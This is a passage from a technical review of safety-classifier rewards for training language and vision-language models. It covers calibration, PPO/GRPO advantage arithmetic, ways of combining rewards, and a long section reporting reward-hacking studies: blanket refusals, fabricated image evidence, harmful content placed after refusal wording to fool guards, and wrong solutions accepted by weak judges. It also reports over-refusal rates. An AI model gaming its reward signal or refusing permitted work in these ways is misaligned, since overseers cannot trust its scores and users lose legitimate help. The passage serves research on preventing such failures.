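Neither setting works well on both datasets, because their annotators followed different rules. The choice of setting mattered less for answers than for prompts. The two settings were within two points of each other on six of the seven English answer datasets, which is encouraging for a reward that scores answers. But the label comes from disagreement between two models rather than between people with known policies, so it still partly mixes doubt with disagreement.

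Some of the miscalibration in other studies probably also comes from disagreement about policy. The Qwen team describe WildGuard as a good match for Aegis but too restrictive for OpenAI Moderation. Liu and colleagues measured WildGuard's ECE at 12% on Aegis and 34% on OpenAI Moderation. Calibrating it perfectly to one dataset would leave it miscalibrated on the other.

Developers who use a three-label guard should therefore choose a policy before they compute the reward. In the earlier example, the reward of −1.61 corresponds to a strict policy. A loose policy would add the probabilities of "safe" and "controversial", 0.20 and 0.75, for a reward of log 0.95, or −0.05. Dropping "controversial" gave −0.22, which matches neither policy.

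### Whether a score responds to the danger

A score can also be statistically reliable for the wrong reason. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, studied a safety score computed with the image-text model CLIP. CLIP measures how similar a picture from a racing simulator is to four captions about safe driving, such as "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely", and to four about danger. The score is a confidence value based on the difference between the two average similarities. The driving policies never received this value, so it could not influence their driving.

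The confidence value fell for about 20 steps before a collision, as one would expect if CLIP had noticed the obstacle. Further tests pointed to a different explanation:

- The fall was larger when the nearest hazard was far away (1.37 standard deviations) than when it was close (0.34, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero).
- A score based only on what all eight captions had in common kept 73% of the effect.
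- Negating the four safe captions hardly changed the result, while captions about unrelated scenes reversed it.

Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the score mostly measured how much the picture looked like a racing car on a track. When a car drifts off course, the picture stops matching that scene before the car hits anything. They did not formally test the difference between near and far hazards, and they ran most of these checks on one small version of CLIP. A larger version separated the safe and dangerous captions better, and its danger score did rise before collisions.

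They also trained driving policies with a reward bonus scaled by the confidence value. The rate of episodes with very high collision costs was 28% without the bonus, 19% with it, and 18% when they replaced the confidence value with a constant. The improvement therefore did not depend on the images CLIP received. An earlier paper, *Vision-Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), found that a similar bonus made driving safer in heavy traffic but more dangerous in light traffic.

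A guard trained on labelled examples may well depend less on the general scene than CLIP, whose similarity score is not a calibrated probability. But a guard could still make this kind of error, and ECE would not detect it. On Qu and colleagues' test set, for instance, an image classifier that recognised only the source of each picture could be accurate and well calibrated without recognising any harm. Tests like the ones with negated captions are easy to run on a guard. With Shieldstral, for example, developers could check that the score reverses when they ask the opposite question.

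### Temperature scaling and contextual calibration

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, T, before turning it into a probability:

q_T = σ(z / T)

Developers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples. A value above 1 reduces confidence, and T = 3 undoes the tripling in the earlier example. With two labels, the method changes neither the classifier's decisions nor its ranking of examples.

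Temperature scaling works very well when the labelled examples resemble the ones the classifier will see. Hu fitted T on half of the test items and measured ECE on the other half, where it fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6. ResponseGuard's ECE fell from 4.3% to 1.5% with a single temperature. Liu and colleagues ran a harder test, fitting T on one dataset of prompts and applying it to all the others. The average ECE on answers fell for eight of the nine guards, but only by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points. For MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated, it rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

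Contextual calibration corrects a guard's bias towards one label and needs no labelled data. Developers give the guard an input with no content, such as a single space, and record the probability of each label. They then divide the guard's later probabilities by these values and rescale the results to sum to 1. The first Llama Guard gave a blank prompt a 75.5% probability of being safe, so calibration lowers a score of 75.5% to 50%. For this model, the correction is equivalent to subtracting 1.13 from every logit for "safe".

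On prompts, contextual calibration lowered the average ECE of five of the six guards that Liu and colleagues tested. WildGuard's ECE rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. It had given the blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the method subtracted 5.3 from its logits, probably far too much. On answers, the method worsened the calibration of seven of the nine guards. The reward scores answers, so temperature scaling is the safer choice.

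Neither method can make a guard score two phrasings of the same refusal alike. With T = 3, the scores of 0.98 and 0.41 become 0.79 and 0.47, and the gap in reward shrinks only from 0.87 to 0.51. Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned guards to give paraphrases similar scores, without new labels, and this also reduced ECE by up to 40%. The benefit was less reliable for new styles such as legal language and pirate talk, where confident "safe" labels became more likely to flip for three of the six guards.

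### Why a correction can fail during training

In theory, a correction could survive training, because answers to the same prompt with the same q keep their relative proportions at the optimum. If 90% of a prompt's answers with q = 0.9 were good before training, 90% are still good at the optimum.

This argument requires the classifier to be calibrated on each prompt, and ECE does not test that. A classifier that rates answers about weapons as too unsafe and answers about self-harm as too safe can have a low ECE because the errors cancel out within each bin. Real training also does more than reweight answers, since an update that makes one high-scoring answer more likely also changes the probability of answers with similar wording, whether or not they are good.

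Rare errors are another problem because they barely affect a test on the starting model's answers. Suppose the model always answers a certain prompt harmfully. The classifier correctly gives most of these answers q = 0.01, but it gives q = 0.99 to one answer in 1,000 that has an unusual form. That mistake adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the ECE on this prompt. Yet the unusual answer makes up 9% of the optimum at β = 1 and practically all of it at β = 0.1. Changing the temperature would not help much, since the unusual answer would still have the highest score.

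Developers can look for such changes by sampling answers from the policy during training, having people label them, and measuring cross-entropy and ECE again. Labeling takes less work for a label-matched reward, where people only have to identify the verdict in each answer, than for a fixed-target reward, where they have to judge harm and may disagree.

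## Reward magnitude: flat regions, extreme penalties and adding other rewards

Even with a perfectly calibrated classifier, the log-likelihood reward is nearly flat for good answers and has no lower limit for bad ones. The effect on training depends on the algorithm and on any other rewards the developers add.

### Flat at the top, unbounded at the bottom

If the algorithm uses rewards without rescaling them, the flat region near q = 1 slows training. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy favours an answer with q = 0.95 over one with q = 0.5 by an extra factor of about 600, but it favours q = 0.999 over q = 0.95 by a factor of only 1.7. Once the classifier is confident about most answers, the KL penalty and any other rewards have more influence on what the policy learns next. This is useful if the classifier can't reliably distinguish 0.95 from 0.999, but if it can, training almost stops improving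 answers that still fail one time in twenty.

A single answer with a very low q can dominate an update. Suppose a PPO batch has 32 answers, as in Qu and colleagues' work, and for simplicity the baseline is the batch average. If 31 answers have q = 0.95 and one has q = 0.000001, the bad answer's advantage is −13.3 and each of the others gets +0.43. The bad answer's advantage is as large in magnitude as the other 31 combined. This is reasonable if the answer is dangerous, but if the classifier scored it wrongly, the update mostly trains the policy on that error. Many PPO programs rescale advantages across the batch, which shrinks these numbers but keeps their proportions.

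### Two groups of four answers under GRPO

GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so it treats both ends of the scale differently. The table shows the advantages for a group of four good answers and for a group with one bad answer, under each reward that developers can compute from q.

| Reward | q = 0.990, 0.992, 0.995, 0.999 | q = 0.001, 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −1.18, −0.59, +0.30, +1.47 | −1.73, +0.56, +0.58, +0.59 |
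| Probability | −1.18, −0.59, +0.29, +1.47 | −1.73, +0.46, +0.58, +0.68 |
| Logit | −0.89, −0.65, −0.12, +1.66 | −1.70, +0.33, +0.50, +0.87 |
| Hard label | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1.73, +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 |

In the group of good answers, the log-likelihoods differ by less than 0.01, but the division turns these differences into full-size signals. Training pushes down the answer with q = 0.990 twice as hard as it pushes up any answer in the other group. Switching to the plain probability makes almost no difference, because the logarithm is almost a straight line over such a short range.

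In the group with one bad answer, that answer determines the standard deviation, so the other three get nearly the same advantage. The policy learns to avoid the bad answer but learns almost nothing about which of the good ones is best. Using the probability as the reward instead of the log-likelihood preserves more of the difference between the good answers.

The division also limits extreme penalties. No advantage in a group of G answers can be larger in magnitude than √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for four answers and 2.65 for eight. The bad answer is already at that limit, so lowering its q from 0.001 to 0.000001 would hardly change its advantage.

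### When the small differences are noise

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation keeps the sign of every advantage but weights each group by the inverse of its spread. Groups that provide the least useful training signal can therefore have as much influence as the others.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus random noise. Suppose the standard deviation within a group is 0.001 for the true log-likelihoods and 0.003 for the noise. The noise then accounts for 90% of the variance, and dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges it along with the signal. In the paper's experiments with a learned preference model, removing this division improved both the quality and the variety of the answers. With sparse, noise-free rewards, removing it made little difference.

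*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image-generation models. Reward models often give similar images nearly equal scores, and the division magnifies the small differences. The paper calls this an "illusory advantage" and attributes reward hacking to it. A safety classifier that scores two phrasings of the same refusal differently could cause the same problem.

Removing the division has a drawback, particularly for the log-likelihood. The advantages in the group of good answers shrink to between −0.004 and +0.005, but the bad answer in the other group gets an advantage of −5.14, about a thousand times as large in magnitude. A compromise is to keep the division but add a larger constant to the standard deviation. A constant of 0.1 would shrink the advantages in the group of good answers by 97% and those in the other group by only 3%. The constant in *SafeCap* is 0.000001, far too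 small to have this effect.

### Clipping and probability floors

Developers can limit the penalty with a floor on q. If the program replaces every q below 0.01 with 0.01, the reward never falls below −4.61. A floor is also necessary when a classifier rounds small probabilities to zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

In the PPO batch above, this floor changes the bad answer's advantage from −13.3 to −4.4. Under GRPO it has almost no effect, and the advantages in the group with one bad answer are still −1.73, +0.55, +0.58 and +0.60.

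A floor also creates a second flat region. Answers with q = 0.0001 and q = 0.008 both get −4.61, so the policy can't learn that the second is less bad. A softer version, log(0.99q + 0.01), gives them −4.60 and −4.02 and also never falls below −4.61.

The floor hardly affects the optimum when β is small. It keeps the multiplier on an answer's probability at or above 0.01^(1/β), which is 0.01 at β = 1 but 10⁻²⁰ at β = 0.1.

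GRPO would benefit more from a ceiling. If the program treats every q above 0.99 as 0.99, all four good answers get the same reward and the group causes no update. The right ceiling depends on how finely the classifier can distinguish good answers, which developers could estimate by scoring paraphrases.

### Prompts on which every answer is unsafe

A hard-label reward gives GRPO no signal when all the answers in a group get the same label. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, studied this problem in text-only reasoning models. If each answer is safe with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both safe and unsafe ones is

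P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If each answer is independently safe with probability p, a group of eight has a 99% chance of containing both safe and unsafe answers at p = 0.5, 34% at p = 0.05 and 8% at p = 0.01. In experiments with a hard-label reward on harmful prompts, half of all groups were entirely unsafe, so GRPO learned nothing from the prompts where the model most needed to improve.

The unsafe answers also became more varied during training. When every advantage is zero, only the KL penalty and the entropy bonus affect the policy. As in Qu and colleagues' objective, together they raise the reference model's probabilities to a power below 1, which makes them more even. Chen and colleagues set both weights to 1, so the power is 0.5, and an unsafe answer that was 100 times as likely as another becomes only 10 times as likely. With Qu and colleagues' weights, the probabilities would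 even out much less.

A log-likelihood would remove most exact ties only if the classifier's output is fine-grained. When Lee and colleagues used the probability as the reward, the rewards within most of their groups on harmful prompts were still equal, and taking the logarithm would not separate them.

Breaking the ties doesn't guarantee that training moves the policy in a useful direction. Suppose four answers have q = 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.008. Their log-likelihoods are evenly spaced, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Training strongly reinforces the fourth answer, which the classifier considers 99.2% likely to be unsafe. Repeated updates might lead the policy towards safe answers if the ranking is right, but they won't if it reflects wording rather than safety. Chen and colleagues also warn that unsafe answers can get positive advantages when their rewards differ.

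*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found this kind of amplification in agents that rarely complete their tasks. When developers add a graded signal to the success reward, groups in which every attempt failed no longer have zero advantages, and GRPO turns tiny differences in the added signal into full-sized advantages. The paper reports that dense rewards for prediction caused such training to collapse. A classifier's scores for eight harmful answers have the same structure, although the paper did not test agents on safety prompts.

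Chen and colleagues addressed the missing direction by adding safe reference answers. Their method, Beacon, maximises the policy's own average log-probability of a safe answer to each harmful prompt, alongside GRPO. It also keeps only the 75% of answer pairs with the largest gaps in advantage. For Qwen3-8B, the average error over three harmfulness tests and one over-refusal test was:

| Method | Average safety error |
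|---|---|
| Original model | 19.6% |
| GRPO | 15.5% |
| GDPO, NGRPO and MDP-GRPO (other fixes for vanishing signals) | 16.1–16.5% |
| Fine-tuning on *ThinkSafe*'s safe answers | 4.5% |
| Beacon | 1.9% |

None of the other fixes improved on plain GRPO. The reference answers came from *ThinkSafe*, and fine-tuning on them without reinforcement learning achieved most of Beacon's gain. Examples of safe answers seem to have mattered more than better use of the reward.

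The paper's test of each component is harder to interpret. Adding the reference answers reportedly cut the average error from 5.2% to 2.4%, while over-refusal rose to 14.4%. If over-refusal counts for a quarter of the average, as in the main results, it alone would contribute 3.6 points, which is more than the reported 2.4% average.

### Reward variance and learning speed

A reward can rank every answer correctly and still teach slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least on the order of

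(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variance here measures how much the reward differs among the starting policy's answers to a prompt. If it falls by a factor of 1,000, the lower bound on training time rises by a factor of 10. The proof assumes exact gradients, very small steps and rewards within a fixed range, so it applies to the log-likelihood only if the log-likelihood has a floor.

They tested the idea on the text-only model Pythia-2.8B, with a large reward model standing in for human preferences. They trained the policy on five smaller reward models and on a version of the large one with the same ranking but compressed scores. After one pass through the data, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The compressed reward was perfectly accurate but led to much slower progress than less accurate rewards. Over longer training,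 though, the inaccurate rewards stopped helping sooner, and the true reward sometimes fell.

Under this theory, the log-likelihood has an advantage on prompts that the policy almost always gets wrong. With a floor at 0.0001 and both rewards scaled to ranges of the same width, the log-likelihood has about 1,000 times the variance of the probability across the four answers with q between 0.001 and 0.008. With q between 0.990 and 0.999, the probability has about 80 times the variance of the log-likelihood. The log-likelihood therefore suits early training on difficult prompts, provided the classifier's small probabilities are meaningful.

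GRPO's division restores the size of the updates, so the argument applies mainly to PPO and to GRPO without the division. In their main experiments, Razin and colleagues used an algorithm that compares answers without this division. They also found that a reward model with high variance for one starting policy may have low variance for another, so developers should measure the variance of the classifier's scores on answers from their own VLM before training.

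### How much length offsets a wrong verdict

When developers add a second reward, its weight determines how much of it makes up for a given fall in the log-likelihood. Qu and colleagues added 4 times the normalised length of the answer. This table shows how much extra length makes up for a fall in q. It assumes that the normalised length runs from 0 to 1, because they do not give its range.

| Fall in q | Fall in log-likelihood | Extra normalised length needed |
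|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 to 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 to 0.10 | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 to 0.02 | 3.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 to 0.01 | 4.60 | 1.15 (impossible) |

If a length of 1 means 200 tokens, five more tokens offset a fall in q from 0.99 to 0.90. An answer of maximum length with a 2% probability of stating the correct verdict scores slightly higher than a very short answer with a 99% probability. Length would add even more to the reward if the program measured it in standard deviations from the average. An answer two standard deviations longer would then gain 8 points, enough to offset a 3,000-fold fall in q.

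Yet accuracy barely changed when Qu and colleagues varied the weight from 0 to 6, probably because length and correctness did not conflict. A long correct answer scores higher than a long wrong one at any weight, and a VLM can easily add sentences after "No". The weight matters when the two goals conflict, for example if longer explanations make the verdict harder for the classifier to detect.

The length bonus may also dominate training once the policy has learned the verdict. Raising q from 0.99 to 1 adds 0.01 to the reward, as much as lengthening the answer by 0.25% of the length range. At the optimum for this objective, an extra 0.1 of normalised length multiplies an answer's probability by about 28. Developers could prevent this by capping the bonus, or by multiplying it by q so that wrong answers receive almost no length bonus.

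### Normalising each reward before adding

The simplest way to combine bounded scores is to average them. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, trained text-only models on the mean of four RoBERTa scores between 0 and 1, for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. They used GRPO with four answers per prompt and no KL penalty. The smallest model's safety score rose from 0.42 to 0.70, but this was measured with the same scorer that provided the reward. With equal weights, an answer whose safety score falls from 1 to 0 still gets the same reward if the other three scores each rise by a third of a point.

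Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, identify another problem with adding rewards before GRPO normalises them. Suppose a group has two answers and each can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are exactly the same, although the better answer now meets both goals. (The paper uses the sample standard deviation, which is why these are not −1 and +1.)

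Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group, adds the results and then rescales the sum across the batch. The totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and +1.41 before the rescaling. In mathematics training with a length limit, accuracy on a competition benchmark was up to 6.3 points higher with GDPO than with GRPO for one model and 2.3 for another.

With the log-likelihood, exact ties are rare, but one very low value can drown out the other reward. Separate normalisation prevents this, but it also discards how bad the low value was. Suppose the group with one bad answer also gets usefulness scores:

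| Method | q = 0.001, useful 1 | q = 0.90, useful 1 | q = 0.95, useful 0.5 | q = 0.99, useful 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then normalise | −1.72 | +0.74 | +0.58 | +0.41 |
| Normalise each, then add | −0.83 | +1.47 | +0.28 | −0.91 |
| Same, with double weight on safety | −2.56 | +2.03 | +0.86 | −0.32 |
| Same, with equal weights and usefulness counted only if q ≥ 0.5 | −2.64 | +2.07 | +0.88 | −0.31 |

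Adding the rewards before normalising them reinforces the useless answer almost as much as the useful ones. Normalising them first corrects that, but with equal weights the useless safe answer then scores below the dangerous one, which is a serious flaw in safety training.

Doubling the weight on safety solves the problem here, but Liu and colleagues found that weights often fail when one goal is much easier than the other, because the policy still optimizes for the easier one. They recommend making the easier reward conditional on the harder one, as in the last row. For harmless prompts, Chen and colleagues instead set the reward to the lower of the safety score and the average of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores. A refusal that scores 0.99 for safety, 0.05 for usefulness and 0.90 for honesty would get 0.65 instead of 0.99.

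### Multiplying usefulness by a risk discount

*SafeCap* avoids a fixed exchange rate by multiplying. A judge model rates each answer's usefulness u and its risk h from 0 to 5, and the answer reward is

R = u · 0.35^h

A fully useful answer gets a reward of 5 if it has no risk, 1.75 at a risk of 1, 0.21 at 3 and 0.03 at 5. An answer must therefore be almost three times as useful to make up for each additional point of risk, whereas with a weighted sum such as u − h, one point of usefulness always offsets one point of risk.

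The reward never falls below zero, which the paper presents as a benefit because negative rewards can favor empty captions and generic refusals. But this reward can favor harmful answers over bare refusals. The judge's instructions give a usefulness of 0 to an answer that "refuses without engaging", so a bare refusal earns 0, while a fully harmful answer earns 0.03. If a group contained only these two kinds in equal numbers, GRPO's normalization would give the harmful answers +1 and the refusals −1. A refusal that gives reasons or offers a safe alternative can earn much more, so the problem arises only when the policy produces no such answers.

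The training also used rewards for the caption and correct formatting, and normalised all three rewards separately. Four versions of Qwen3.5 trained for 200 steps with eight answers per prompt. Below, safety is the average score on five benchmarks and general ability is the average on six other image benchmarks, with the model writing a caption before its answer.

| Model | Safety, untrained, no caption | Safety, untrained, with caption | Safety, trained, with caption | General ability, before and after |
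|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 51.2 | 42.0 | 46.0 | 45.6, 52.0 |
| 2B-Base | 35.0 | 41.7 | 45.4 | 39.0, 46.1 |
| 4B | 57.0 | 50.4 | 57.1 | 52.0, 56.5 |
| 4B-Base | 38.3 | 40.4 | 59.4 | 53.1, 53.1 |

The gain for 4B-Base is large, and neither supervised fine-tuning (43.2) nor DPO (41.4) came close on the same data. But asking the two instruction-tuned models to write a caption first made them less safe, and training only brought the 4B model back to its original level and left the 2B model below its own.

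The paper also compared other ways to combine usefulness and risk. When the model wrote a caption, a linear reward, αu − βh, gave a safety score 5.1 points higher than the multiplicative reward but reduced general ability. Without a caption, its safety score was 2.0 points lower. A version that penalised risk only above a threshold gave a smaller safety gain and also lowered general ability.

*SafeCap* attributes part of the linear reward's higher score to refusals. The refusal rate rose from 55% to 63% on one benchmark of harmful requests hidden in images and from 50% to 56% on another, but stayed below 2% on two general benchmarks. Refusing more harmful requests is not necessarily a fault, so the increase is weak evidence against the linear reward. The paper also omits the linear reward's coefficients, α and β, and different values might have given a better balance.

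Smaller differences in these experiments are hard to separate from chance. The standard deviation of safety scores across three repeated 100-step runs of 4B-Base was 1.1 points. At the same stage, a stronger discount of 0.20 per risk point raised safety by 1.7 points, and a weaker one of 0.50 lowered it by 1.5. Removing separate normalisation lowered safety by 2.0 points with a caption and 2.7 without one. Chen and colleagues found no safety benefit from GDPO, so the evidence for separate normalisation in safety training is still weak.

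### Direct comparisons of the three rewards

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have trained the same model on the log-likelihood, the probability and the hard label from one safety classifier. Lee and colleagues compared the probability with the hard label. Fu and colleagues compared the probability with its logarithm, but for a preference model.

The calculations above suggest that if a classifier gives nearly every answer a probability close to 0 or 1, the three rewards produce almost the same GRPO advantages in mixed groups. The choice of reward should matter more under PPO, where the log-likelihood's large penalties keep their size, and on prompts where every answer is bad.

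A fair experiment would have to tune β separately for each reward, because their scales differ.

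## Reward hacking: higher classifier scores without safer behaviour

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy reward but performance on the real goal stays the same or gets worse. With a classifier reward, the classifier's scores keep rising while ratings from people, or from a judge not used in training, do not improve. Reward-model studies from around 2023 used the term "over-optimisation" for a common version of this, in which answers improve at first and then get worse while the reward continues to rise.

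### Hacking, classifier errors and failure to learn

Every classifier scores some answers incorrectly. Such an error becomes reward hacking only when training makes the incorrectly scored answers more common. A policy can also fail to improve because the task is too hard for it or the training is too short, and in those cases the reward may not be the cause.

An experiment on school mathematics distinguishes these cases well. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and no KL penalty. The reward was a frozen language model's probability that the solution was correct, calibrated on answers from before training. In control runs, the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows results on new problems before training and after 150 steps.

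| Policy | Source of reward | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B judge | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | 7B judge | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 0.5B | Correct answers | – | 33% → 32% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B judge | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5B | 7B judge | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| 1.5B | Correct answers | – | 61% → 65% |

The larger policy improved by 5.4 percentage points on a bigger test when the reward was accurate. It did not improve with the 7B judge, so its lack of progress there is due to the reward. The smaller policy made no detectable progress even with an accurate reward, so it may simply have failed to learn under the 7B judge. However, its collapse to 9% under the 1.5B judge is clear reward hacking.

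The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly ordinary, fluent solutions. In one, every step was correct except the final sum, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. Calibrating the judge beforehand did not prevent this, because the calibration applied to the answers the policy gave before training.

### Forms of reward hacking

The simplest form of reward hacking is refusing every prompt. A guard model is correct to label each refusal "safe", but the reward leaves out part of what the developers want. A closely related form is the fixed template, where the policy gives nearly the same answer to every prompt. Qu and colleagues added their length bonus to prevent one such template, the bare "No".

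A VLM can also invent visual evidence. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a question about a chart correctly but supports the answer with details that are not in the chart. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a model ignores the image and guesses the answer from the wording of the question. A classifier that reads only text, like Qu and colleagues', cannot detect either problem.

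Finally, the policy can learn to write text that the classifier misclassifies. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that responses with refusal wording are almost always labelled "harmless" in two common training datasets, and that many guards, especially smaller ones, rely too much on this wording. Reinforcement learning can find such a weakness without anyone looking for it. When Lee and colleagues used the guard WildGuard as the reward, the number of answers that WildGuard confidently passed but one reference judge flagged as harmful rose late in training. Most of these answers began with a refusal and then gave the requested content.

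### Training a model on Qwen3Guard's labels

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (October 2025) contains the clearest example of a model learning to refuse everything. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B, a text-only model, on harmful prompts with hard labels from Qwen3Guard. They used only prompts for which eight sampled answers included both safe and unsafe ones. The guard-only reward, described earlier, was 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the reasoning and the answer "safe", and 0 otherwise.

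The hybrid reward also used h, a helpfulness score for the answer from a separate reward model called WorldPM:

- r = min(−10, h) if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe
- r = min(−5, h) if the answer is a refusal
- r = h otherwise

An unsafe answer can therefore get a reward of at most −10, and a refusal at most −5. As long as the helpfulness scores stay above these caps, a refusal gets a higher reward than an unsafe answer, and a safe, helpful answer gets a higher reward than both.

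Because the policy might have learned to exploit Qwen3Guard, the Qwen team measured safety separately with Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, and with WildGuard, which they also used to count refusals. The last column is the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness.

| Mode | Reward | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | None (original model) | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
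| Without thinking | Guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Without thinking | Hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| With thinking | None (original model) | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| With thinking | Guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
| With thinking | Hybrid | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 benign ones, so a model that refused exactly the harmful prompts would have a refusal rate of 90%. A high rate is therefore not a fault in itself. But if the 96.6% covers the whole test set, the guard-only model refused about 2,135 prompts, including at least 135 (64%) of the benign ones.

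The hybrid reward solved this problem. The model trained with it refused less often than the original and was still much safer according to both judges, though the size of the improvement is less certain. In non-thinking mode, the share of unsafe answers fell by 95% according to WildGuard, but by only 74% according to Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-235B is also not entirely independent of Qwen3Guard, since a version of it helped to label Qwen3Guard's training data. In thinking mode, the hybrid reward lowered the score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, from 55.9% to 51.2%.

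Replacing the hard label with a log-likelihood would probably not have prevented the guard-only model's failure, because plain refusals also score close to the maximum under that reward.

Penalising refusals of benign prompts helps, but the benefit does not always extend to harmless prompts that look harmful. Lee and colleagues included such a penalty in all their runs, but Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal, still rose from 18% before training to 48% after one run with the probability reward and 77% after another. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell slightly in one run and by almost half in the other. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) also found that detailed rewards for the final answer were not enough to teach one model both to be safe and to avoid over-refusal.

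### Reward hacking in a vision-language model

Yao and colleagues ran the most direct study of reward hacking in VLMs. They gave models an image and a request, and the models had to help with benign requests and refuse risky ones. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on example answers, and then trained them with GRPO on 649 examples and a KL weight of 0.04. They compared three rewards:

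- **Outcome-only.** The reward depends on the known risk label and on whether the answer contains a refusal phrase. For a risky request, a refusal earns +3 and any other answer −3. For a benign request, a refusal earns −1.5 and any other answer +1.5.
- **Answer-aware.** This reward halves a similar refusal score and adds 3√c, where c is the share of the words in a reference answer that the model's answer contains.
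- **Evidence-aware.** This adds a bonus for mentioning items from a list of what the image shows, and a penalty for content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference answer.

All three rewards also subtract a small amount per word and penalise repetition. The outcome-only reward has two weaknesses. If a model believes that a request is risky with probability p, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering whenever 6p > 3(1 − p), which means whenever p exceeds one third. And any answer to a benign request earns +1.5, even if it has nothing to do with the image.

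The judge was Qwen3-VL-235B, which was not used in this training. It received the image, the risk label and a reference answer, and labelled whether each answer was hacking, such as a needless refusal or a generic reply. The hacking rate is the share of answers it labelled as hacking. The judge also scored answers produced before and after reinforcement learning on a scale of 0 to 10, and the "worse rate" is the share whose score fell.

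| Measure | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking rate, outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Hacking rate, answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Hacking rate, evidence-aware | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Worse rate, answer-aware | 40.0% | 35.3% | 41.7% | 26.4% |

Under the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the 32B model's answers were worse than before, but the judge classified only 18.3% as hacking, so at least a third got worse in some other way. The model's average score fell by 0.64 points, compared with 0.98 for the 2B model. With the answer-aware reward, the average score rose at every model size, though at least a quarter of the answers got worse.

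Yao and colleagues also measured the hacking rate only among answers that earned a higher reward than the model's earlier answer to the same request. In several settings this rate was higher than the overall rate, so gains in reward were concentrated on bad answers. They take this as proof that reinforcement learning creates new failures, but some of these failures may not be new, because the measure can include cases where the earlier answer was already bad.

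#### Ambiguous requests

Adding requests of low or medium risk to both the training and the test data increased hacking. Under the outcome-only reward, hacking rose from 42.6% to 48.1% for the 2B model and from 33.2% to 39.3% for the 4B model. Part of this rise comes from the reward itself, which gives 2 points for refusing an ambiguous request and 0.5 for answering it. Under the answer-aware reward, which slightly favours answering, hacking still rose by 3 to 5 percentage points at every model size. Because the test had also become harder, these increases do not show that the models handled clear requests any worse.

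#### Training algorithms

Yao and colleagues compared three algorithms using a deliberately bad reward. It gave +5 to one exact refusal sentence, +1 to other answers containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 to everything else, regardless of the image. The algorithms were GRPO; DAPO, a GRPO variant that clips updates differently; and RLOO, which compares each answer with the average reward of the others in its group.

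The hacking rate was 48–53% with GRPO and 67–68% with RLOO. With DAPO, it fell from 67% for the 2B model to 46% for the 8B model. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when developers are unsure about a reward, because its normalisation weakens extreme signals. However, the best policy under this reward is to repeat the refusal sentence forever, and GRPO was the slowest to raise the reward in the 2B runs. GRPO may have hacked less partly because it had learned less, and longer training could remove this advantage.

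#### Unreliable checks of the image

The evidence-aware reward uses more information about the image than the answer-aware one, yet its hacking rate was 2 to 3 percentage points higher at all four sizes. A model can get the evidence bonus by naming objects without using them in its reasoning. With 320 test examples, each difference is small enough to be due to chance, but all four are in the same direction.

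On questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the word list with a VLM that judged whether the answer was grounded in the image, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual checks help only when reliable. That is plausible, but the improvement is small, and the comparison changed the task as well as the check.

#### What carries over to classifier rewards

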